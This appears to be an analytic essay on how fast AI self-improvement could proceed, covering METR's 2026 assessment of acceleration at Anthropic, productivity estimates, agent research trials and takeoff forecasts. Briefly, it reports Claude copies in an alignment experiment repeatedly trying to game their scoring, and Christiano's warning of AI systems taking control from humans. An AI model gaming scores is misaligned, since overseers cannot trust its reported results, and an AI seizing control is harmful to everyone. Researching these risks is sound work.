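The main reply is that an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training finishes, without waiting for customers, regulators or clinical trials. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues along these lines against the claims that adoption will be slow and that AI progress faces strict speed limits. Adoption inside companies has been fast. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent to over 80% in 16 months, much faster than factories adopted electricity.

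Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces much of the disagreement to where AI progress happens. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on a repeated back-and-forth between research and real-world use, so slow adoption also slows the improvement of AI. For example, collecting records of how people do their jobs could take years. Forethought, however, doubts that a shortage of such data would stop an intelligence explosion.

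Narayanan suggests that takeoff could also stay slow because a closed research loop might not achieve much. A company could claim to have self-improving AI when its system merely tries many small changes to a training method and keeps those that work. In July 2026 he expected such a system to make AI faster and cheaper, but not much more creative, because no one knows how to score creativity. He also thought language models were nowhere close to finding surprising connections between distant fields. That claim already looks dated, because Claude's 3SUM algorithm grew out of a question about cryptography. But mathematics has reliable checkers, so his doubt is still reasonable for research that is hard to score.

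Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer is that even if AI did improve itself in the laboratory, it couldn't remove obstacles outside. This is convincing about clinical trials and labour law, but it concerns AI's effects, whereas the AI Futures Project is talking mainly about AI's abilities. Both could be right, since a company might have superintelligence while hospitals and factories looked much as they do now. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026), the policy writer Dean Ball considers a milder case, in which automated research greatly speeds up AI progress and most people hardly notice, because AI was already improving faster than they could follow.

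It is harder to say how long that gap could last. On the fast-takeoff view that Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence, physical technology improves little while AI is improving itself, then makes centuries of progress within months or even days. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, because even superhuman AI would need time for experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval. People can shorten some of these delays by acting urgently. In 2020, companies took Covid-19 vaccines from design to emergency authorisation in under a year, though a trial that has to follow patients for five years can't be sped up in the same way.

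Slow adoption is also a poor safeguard against harm. A hacker with a capable model doesn't need hospitals to reorganise or regulators to approve anything. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about biology: a virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Obstacles in the physical world can therefore hold back defences more than attacks.

### Which brakes slow what

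Some of these factors limit how fast AI research can ever go, some delay when it starts to accelerate, and others affect only how soon the rest of society changes.

| Brake | Main effect | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI never learns to do | Lowers the peak pace | Ways to do research with less of that work |
| Tasks that AI learns slowly | Delays the start | Faster growth in AI's abilities |
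| Long training runs | Lowers the peak pace, most of all in the fastest scenarios | Shorter runs, or improving existing models |
| Work that must happen in order | Lowers the peak pace | Faster chips, fewer rounds of experiments, better coordination |
| Unreliable AI and slow reorganisation | Delays effects on society | More reliable AI and better-adapted organisations |
| Rules on using AI, and physical trials | Delays effects on society | Faster approval and faster ways to test |

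The tightest limit on research sets its peak pace, so the limits don't simply add up. If the tasks that still need humans would let research go 100 times as fast, but the steps that must be done in order allow only 20 times, automating more tasks won't help until researchers find ways to do more steps at once. A forecast that includes only one of these limits will therefore tend to predict too fast a takeoff.

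Slow adoption can also delay the start of takeoff. If businesses took decades to find profitable uses for AI, AI companies would struggle to pay for more data centres, and automated research might arrive years later. Slow adoption would matter much less if a company already had enough chips when its AI became able to do the research.

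## What has been measured so far?

Until 2026, outsiders had to judge how much AI was speeding up AI research mostly from public benchmarks and companies' own claims. This year METR examined Anthropic's internal records, and OpenAI began to publish detailed figures on how its researchers use AI.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied whether progress at Anthropic had sped up, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to stop it. They saw benchmark scores, training records, figures on algorithmic efficiency and staff surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. METR published its conclusions in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Mowshowitz quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

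The scores covered several unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic itself had estimated a smaller acceleration, 1.7 times, without the newest of these.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also weighing other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

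METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic's research would now be 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, compared with twice as fast with it. AI would then be speeding up the research by a factor of about 1.7. That is consistent with Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research (Benzinga, 2026). But METR also reviewed that report and thought the public version understated the acceleration, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

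Part of the doubling may reflect Anthropic's slow start. METR notes that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leading developers. Suppose the leaders gain 14 index points a year, and a company that was gaining 8 starts to gain 15. That company's pace has nearly doubled, but the best AI is improving hardly any faster.

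OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change across the field. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, though the two versions of the index may not match exactly.

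Even if training compute didn't cause the acceleration, more staff, more compute for experiments or more spending on data could have. Naam cites an analysis by Imas and Garicano, who think Anthropic's inputs, including its spending, grew fast enough to account for a large part of the acceleration. They don't settle how much AI contributed. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

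Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The METR researchers who saw the evidence still disagree about how to interpret it.

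METR's finding on bottlenecks matters most for takeoff, but METR has little confidence in it. The team saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress within 12 months. However, its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it warns that it may have missed something important. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot compare it with published estimates of how much a shortage of compute for experiments would slow research.

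A doubled pace could come from one large improvement in research tools, after which the pace would hold steady, or from a strong feedback loop that makes progress self-sustaining, in which case the pace would keep rising. A year of scores from a few models isn't enough to tell which is happening.

### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, they estimated that its best unreleased model made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into their answers.

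People can misjudge whether AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial doesn't show how much they help now. METR (2026) thought a staff survey in one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

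It also isn't clear what "12 times as productive" means. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. On a straightforward reading, that claim means Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical employees did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely at the time.

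Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out the gain from Anthropic's output instead. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that each contributor was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI gave them no help with anything else. If M is the increase in code and β is the share of time they used to spend on it, a standard formula gives a researcher's overall gain as

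U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

So eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. Even that gain doesn't carry over fully to the company's progress, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

research speed = (researcher productivity)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With the same compute, research goes about 1.8 times as fast when researchers are 2.8 times as productive. For research to go twice as fast, they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. Even if Anthropic's employees really were 12 times as productive, research would go only about four times as fast.

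Kwa's figure of 2.8 for the overall gain depends little on how well extra code can replace other kinds of work. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding more than 20 times as fast for code output to rise eightfold, which frees many hours for other work. If code replaces other work well, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same rise in output.

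This works only because the increase is close to eightfold. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. For a 45-fold increase, the same model gives a gain of about 3.7 to 12 times over the same range of elasticities, which would make research two to four times as fast. Code output is therefore becoming a less useful measure as its growth speeds up.

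The new code may also be worth less per line, because AI may write longer programs to do the same job and people now ask for tools they would not have bothered to build by hand. Allowing for this, Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

| Measure | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff polls | 12 times | Employees' guesses about their own output, with AI and without |
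| Code per contributor, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 times | A researcher's whole output, with coding agents and without |
| The same estimate in Greenblatt's formula | 1.7 times | The speed of research on the same compute, with coding agents and without |
| METR's benchmark estimate | 1.9 times | Growth in scores since October 2025, compared with growth before |

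OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports a more concrete survey, which asked the company's research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If six people with agents get as much done as ten without, each gets about 1.7 times as much done. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes research about 1.3 times as fast, and the answer about compute implies about 1.2 times. These estimates rest on guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they are much lower than the figures from Anthropic's polls.

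Usage has grown faster than any of these measures. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher used about $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Researchers presumably find this worthwhile, but usage is an input to research, so it doesn't show how much faster research is going. The number of experiments per researcher is closer to an output. It reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal, and the company doesn't separate the effect of AI use from that of the added compute.

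### What public benchmarks show

METR's time horizons are the longest public record of how well AI works on its own. METR gives models tasks with known human completion times, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds 50% of the time and 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about three hours at 80%.

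The time horizon has also been growing faster. METR used to estimate that it doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update, puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year. That is a doubling about every three and a half months, somewhat faster than the average of 131 days since 2023. The commentary predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a large share of compute and developers could no longer scale it up so quickly.

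Long time horizons are hard to measure because METR has few tasks that take people a day or more. METR estimated the length of task that Opus 4.5 can complete 50% of the time, and the upper end of the range was over 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise. Anthropic has a similar problem, since its most concrete internal tests no longer measure much of the improvement in its models.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested whether the pace of AI progress had changed on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, a combined score from several mathematics tests, and a coding benchmark called WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results, including a straight line and a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. They then checked how well each predicted the next six months of results.

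Progress had clearly sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines predicted progress best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning models scored higher than the earlier trend implied, and later ones improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

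This acceleration is poor evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development, because it coincided with people introducing a new way of training and using models. Several of the accelerating curves also fitted almost as well as the two lines, so the test can't show whether growth will continue to speed up. METR's comparison at Anthropic is more informative about self-improvement, because the period before October 2025 already included reasoning models, so they are less likely to explain the doubling since then.

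Benchmarks tend to test work that a computer can check. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Work that passes a test also isn't always good enough to use. One of METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automated tests in a widely used benchmark.

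### Giving AI a whole research project

In July, Kirgis and colleagues, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), asked AI agents to answer the main research questions from two unpublished papers, then had the original authors review the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate check on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. They had six days, chips for experiments and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

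The agents did all the engineering by themselves. They read earlier work, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Their judgement was much worse. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When automated reviews turned up problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else, and they finished with more than half their budget unspent.

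The study covered only two projects, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred the approach they had spent months on. But a shortage of time or compute can't explain the result, since the agents left much of their budget unused.

Agents have done much better when a project has a single score to improve. In an experiment by Anthropic, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using judgements from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude copies reached 0.97 after another five days. But the best method produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task,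 and then the results*. The copies had also repeatedly tried to game the scoring. Agents are evidently very good at finding ways to raise a score in a small experiment, but a software intelligence explosion would need their discoveries to work in the largest models too.

### The gap between benchmarks and real work

Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how much research AI can do by itself. His evidence comes from *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI's first detailed report on the subject. OpenAI used an AI system to estimate how long a person would need for each task its researchers gave to agents, and to judge whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes.

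Agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time, even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimated from OpenAI's chart that the agents' time horizon at 80% success was about 15 minutes for January to July as a whole, and similar in July alone. GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score implied a benchmark time horizon of about four hours, 16 times Naam's estimate. The *AI 2027* scenario had projected about 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times Naam's estimate.

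Naam repeated the comparison in November with newer data. He put the time horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google. Estimates from benchmarks were now 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's time horizon had also grown much more slowly since June than the benchmarks or *AI 2027* would suggest. He concluded that forecasts that extend the benchmark trend are wrong about both AI's current abilities and how fast they are growing.

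Differences in how fast people work could explain much of the gap. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. At ten times the speed, a four-hour benchmark task might take one of OpenAI's researchers only 24 minutes, not far from Naam's September estimate of 15 minutes, and the November gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. But ten is the top of the range, so the difference in speed may explain less of the gap.

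The picture also changes at lower success rates. OpenAI's November report gives results for longer tasks that agents completed by themselves:

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded on almost half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, so their time horizon at 50% success was probably around two hours. They were more successful on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the time horizon at these lower success rates more than doubled in seven months, even though Naam finds slow growth at 80% success. Agents seem to be getting better at long tasks faster than they are eliminating failures on short ones.

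Some of this improvement may not be real. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If researchers have learned to assign only the long tasks that agents handle well, success rates will rise even if the models stay the same.

Naam also argues that fully automated research would require AI to complete a great many tasks in a row, over weeks or months. However, multiplying success rates on short tasks gives much too pessimistic an estimate for long ones. Agents succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks. If a four-hour task consisted of 16 such steps, and one failure ruined it, agents would complete it less than 3% of the time, but they completed 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. Part of the difference may come from how researchers choose tasks,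 but agents must also be noticing and correcting many of their own mistakes.

Results vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. An average over all tasks can hide a few kinds of work that agents can hardly do, and these will increasingly limit the pace of progress as AI takes over the rest.

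A short time horizon at 80% success is compatible with METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. METR was told that AI speeds up research there mainly by assisting people, and people can check and correct its work. At OpenAI, researchers had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the months before September. Anthropic's data also show that people remain involved. The company's own models classified 26% of its research and development work in August as led by Claude, up from under 1% in February, but Naam points out that the company recorded no cases in which AI did such work entirely by itself.

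People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some pre-training researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

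## How fast do the forecasting models say takeoff will be?

Several researchers have estimated how long takeoff would last, using models that combine the feedback loop with limits on compute, labour and training time. The start and end points of takeoff vary between models, so two estimates can differ without contradicting each other. Most of these forecasts assume that no one deliberately slows AI development.

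### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Davidson's model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) builds on Bio Anchors, a 2020 report in which Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train AGI and when developers could afford it. Cotra assumed that algorithms and chips would improve at steady rates. In Davidson's model, those rates depend on research effort, and AI does part of the research before it can do all of it.

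Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. The world was then spending only about $20 billion a year on AI software research and $100 billion on hardware research, so he expected investment to surge. He also expected AI to have automated 20–40% of the tasks in AI research by that point, which would make the research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. This speedup grows as AI takes over more tasks, and in the simulations it shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

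Davidson's central estimate was three years from AI able to do 20% of tasks to AI able to do all of them, with a 25% chance of less than one year and an 80% chance of less than ten. He expected superintelligence less than a year later, because developers would have so much AI labour to put into research. If takeoff is measured by AI research tasks alone, from 20% to all of them, the chance that it takes under three years falls from about 50% to about 30%, because research is automated earlier than the rest of the economy.

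The result also depends on how much compute AGI needs. Davidson's median estimate was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. If the median were 10^31, the chance of a takeoff under one year would rise from 25% to 40%. Developers would then reach the 20% mark while they could still expand quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have improved faster than he assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model is now mostly of historical interest, because researchers no longer have to guess from compute alone how much AI helps with research.

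### After AI takes over the research

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulations for Forethought start later, when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, that each system is as capable as that person but thinks 30 times as fast, and that the company gets no more chips after that. In the simulations, better software alone has about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten.

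Davidson and Houlden used several methods to estimate how much faster software research would become at the start:

- Five AI researchers gave overall estimates that imply a tenfold speed-up.
- When the same researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up.
- Other researchers estimated how much less they would achieve with a tenth of the compute, which implies a 21-fold speed-up.
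- A simple growth model gives 15-fold. Having 30 times as many researchers makes research 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast makes it another 5.5 times as fast.

They chose a lower range, from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements.

The distance to the ultimate limits of software is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden think training could become 2 to 6 factors of ten more efficient before it matched human learning. To estimate how much further it could improve, they listed ways in which human learning falls short of ideal. For example, people don't live long enough to give a brain as large as ours enough data, which might account for 1 to 5 factors of ten. Human experts also spend little of their lives studying their own field, and much of what they study could be better explained. Together with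 other gains, these would put the limit 4 to 14 factors of ten beyond human learning. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice. Even the low end is far beyond any gain in training efficiency that researchers have measured.

They estimated the returns to research effort by adjusting a figure of 1.4 from research on image recognition. They doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raised it again for improvements made after pre-training. They then reduced it because the supply of chips would be fixed and good ideas would become scarcer. The result is 1.2, just above 1, the threshold for progress to accelerate. Without the doubling, the same steps would give about 0.6.

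But the 60% and 20% figures depend little on whether progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so fitting three years of progress into one with no new chips requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. Their range for the initial speed-up already gives a 60% chance of exceeding that. Fitting ten years into one requires a 20-fold speed-up, which the range gives a 17% chance. In the full simulations, ten years of progress fit into one 18% of the time. The feedback loop speeds up progress in some simulations, while progress slows in others as it approaches limits, and the effects roughly cancel out. The two figures therefore mostly reflect Davidson and Houlden's judgement about the initial speed-up, which rests heavily on surveys of a few researchers.

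### Coding, judgement and explosion

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, divides the process into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder (AC), which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The original version estimated when the AC would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, then adjusting for slower growth in compute and for AI's help with research.

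The second stage runs from an AC to a SAR. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but it soon lacks the compute to run them all. Progress then depends on research taste, which is the ability to choose good directions, pick the right experiments and learn from their results. In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

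Better taste can keep research accelerating by itself if it improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's settings, the median result is that taste improves too slowly, so each doubling in the speed of research would take 20% longer than the last if nothing else improved. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. In the rest, AI can still reach superintelligence but may have to wait for more compute.

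The model gives a 26% chance of going from an AC to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. The results depend most on how quickly taste improves. No one had measured that well, so the team estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other tasks.

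### How the forecasts moved

When the team published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, already thought 2028 was a better median date for an intelligence explosion. *Introducing AI 2027*, by another team member, says the others' estimates were later, some in the early 2030s, and suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

In the December 2025 model with Lifland's median settings, a superhuman coder (somewhat more capable than an AC) arrived in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old model. About two years of that five-year delay came from a lower estimate of how much early AI speeds up research. The old model had in effect assumed that ideas never get harder to find, and a bug had also exaggerated the help from early AI. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and including experiment compute added about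 another. Changes to other settings accounted for the rest.

By August 2026 the forecast dates were getting earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. The simplest version of the coding forecast uses three numbers, which Kokotajlo guessed. He guessed that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an AC would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, so an AC would arrive in May 2028. Kokotajlo's own median date for an AC was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The update also changed the model to include the time that training runs take, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

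The November update followed METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expected a SAR in 2027. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030, according to a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. They also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, so they evidently thought takeoff by their definition could easily take less than a year.

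Most of the simple extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) between July 2027 and mid-2028. Rerunning the full model and keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median date of February 2027.

Keeping only those simulations makes sense if the model is sound and only its settings were wrong. But a result that the model gave less than a 4% chance is also evidence that something in its structure is wrong, and the authors haven't established what. The method also favours fast takeoffs. In the December version, 17% of all simulations accelerated at least as strongly as the old *AI 2027* model, compared with 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo doubted this link between early arrival and fast takeoff, because a later arrival would leave more time for chips to accumulate. Also requiring the simulations to show only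 a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the predicted dates later.

The measurement may also be too high. At the low end of METR's range, progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, and if AI caused 80% of that extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so a result at the low end would not have been surprising.

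### Cotra's extrapolation and Christiano's warnings

Cotra works backwards from the same METR finding to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so for AI to double the overall pace, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast. Research on algorithms needs compute for experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour must become roughly ten times as productive. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day in the outside world.

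If that gain keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though Cotra herself calls the extrapolation naive. According to Mother Jones, she agrees that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

Cotra's tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but it is four times Kwa's central estimate of 2.5. By Cotra's formula, a 2.5-fold gain in labour would make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast, and overall progress would be only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. So either Kwa's estimate is much too low, or AI explains less of Anthropic's acceleration than Cotra assumes.

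In the November lectures, Christiano said there was a high risk of AI systems taking control from humans within three years, and some risk within six to 12 months. His forecast doesn't come from a model, and he said no quantitative model could supply a probability. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow, and thought a year might bring ten years' worth of progress. AI's results in mathematics and computer science and the report on Anthropic had changed his mind in the preceding two months.

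This is a large change for Christiano, who was long the best-known gradualist. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* records that in 2021 he already saw about a one-in-three chance that takeoff, whenever it came, would be fast. He now gives similar odds to superintelligence arriving within a single year. His change of mind is more informative than another warning from someone who always expected a fast takeoff, although it rests partly on the same METR report.

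### The slower forecasts

With its median settings, Epoch AI's economic model GATE gave a later date for AGI, 2034, as the AI Futures Project reported in December 2025. Like Davidson's 2023 model, GATE estimates how much compute AGI needs and lets AI take over research tasks along the way. The 2034 date is a forecast of when AGI arrives, not how fast takeoff will be, and GATE's developers don't claim that it handles the period after full automation well. A late AGI date is compatible with a fast takeoff, so GATE provides little support for a slow one.

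Erdil and Barnett made a more direct case in 2025, doubting that a software intelligence explosion could improve algorithms more than about tenfold before a shortage of compute stopped it. Forethought expects such an explosion to improve algorithms by at least several factors of ten. No one has tested either estimate, because AI doesn't yet do all the research at any company and the leading developers keep adding chips. METR's tentative finding that no bottleneck was imminent at Anthropic counts slightly against Erdil and Barnett's view.

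Naam makes the most developed recent argument for a slower takeoff in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, which concludes that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He accepts that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he found a gap between benchmarks and real research. That gap counts most against the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, which relied on METR's time horizons. The August version gave more weight to coding speed-ups, and the November forecasts rely mainly on Anthropic's acceleration. But METR's public evidence for that acceleration also comes largely from benchmark scores.

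Mowshowitz is between the two sides. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

| Forecast | Main inputs | Structure | Result | Most sensitive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Compute needed for AGI, research spending | AI gradually takes over software and hardware research | About 3 years from 20% of tasks to 100% | How much compute AGI needs |
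| Forethought, 2025 | Researcher surveys, past efficiency gains | AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips | About 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in one, 20% for over 10 | The initial speed-up |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Time horizons, compute, research taste | AI automates coding, then taste, then improves itself | AC to superintelligence: 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 | How fast research taste improves |
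| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | METR's findings, Anthropic's data | Simple extrapolations and selected simulations | SAR in 2027, 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | That AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold |
| Cotra, November 2026 | METR's findings | Extends the current acceleration | Superintelligence within a year | That the acceleration keeps compounding |
| GATE | Compute needed for AGI | AI gradually takes over research tasks | AGI in 2034, no reliable takeoff length | How much compute AGI needs |
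| Naam, September 2026 | Data on AI's contribution to research | Tests whether the loop sustains itself | Loop 5–10 times too weak | How much extra AI labour adds |

### What their agreement is worth

Several of these forecasts point to a fast takeoff, but they are far from independent. Davidson's two models and the AI Futures Model all assume that progress depends on research effort and that ideas get harder to find. None of them separately limits how much work researchers can usefully do in parallel. If Trammell is right that such a limit matters, they would all tend to be wrong in the same direction.

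The forecasts also share data. Davidson and Houlden draw heavily on one 2024 study of algorithmic progress, as did Davidson's earlier paper with Eth, which argued that a software intelligence explosion was plausible. In November, Cotra started from METR's report, and so did Lifland and colleagues. Benjamin Todd separately extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads, and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's remark that this result agrees with other methods, but one of those methods uses the same Anthropic figures.

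If METR's estimate had a 30% chance of being badly wrong, five forecasts that depend on it would have a 30% chance of all failing together. If each forecast relied on its own independent measurement instead, with the same chance of being badly wrong, the chance that all five would fail would be about 0.2%.

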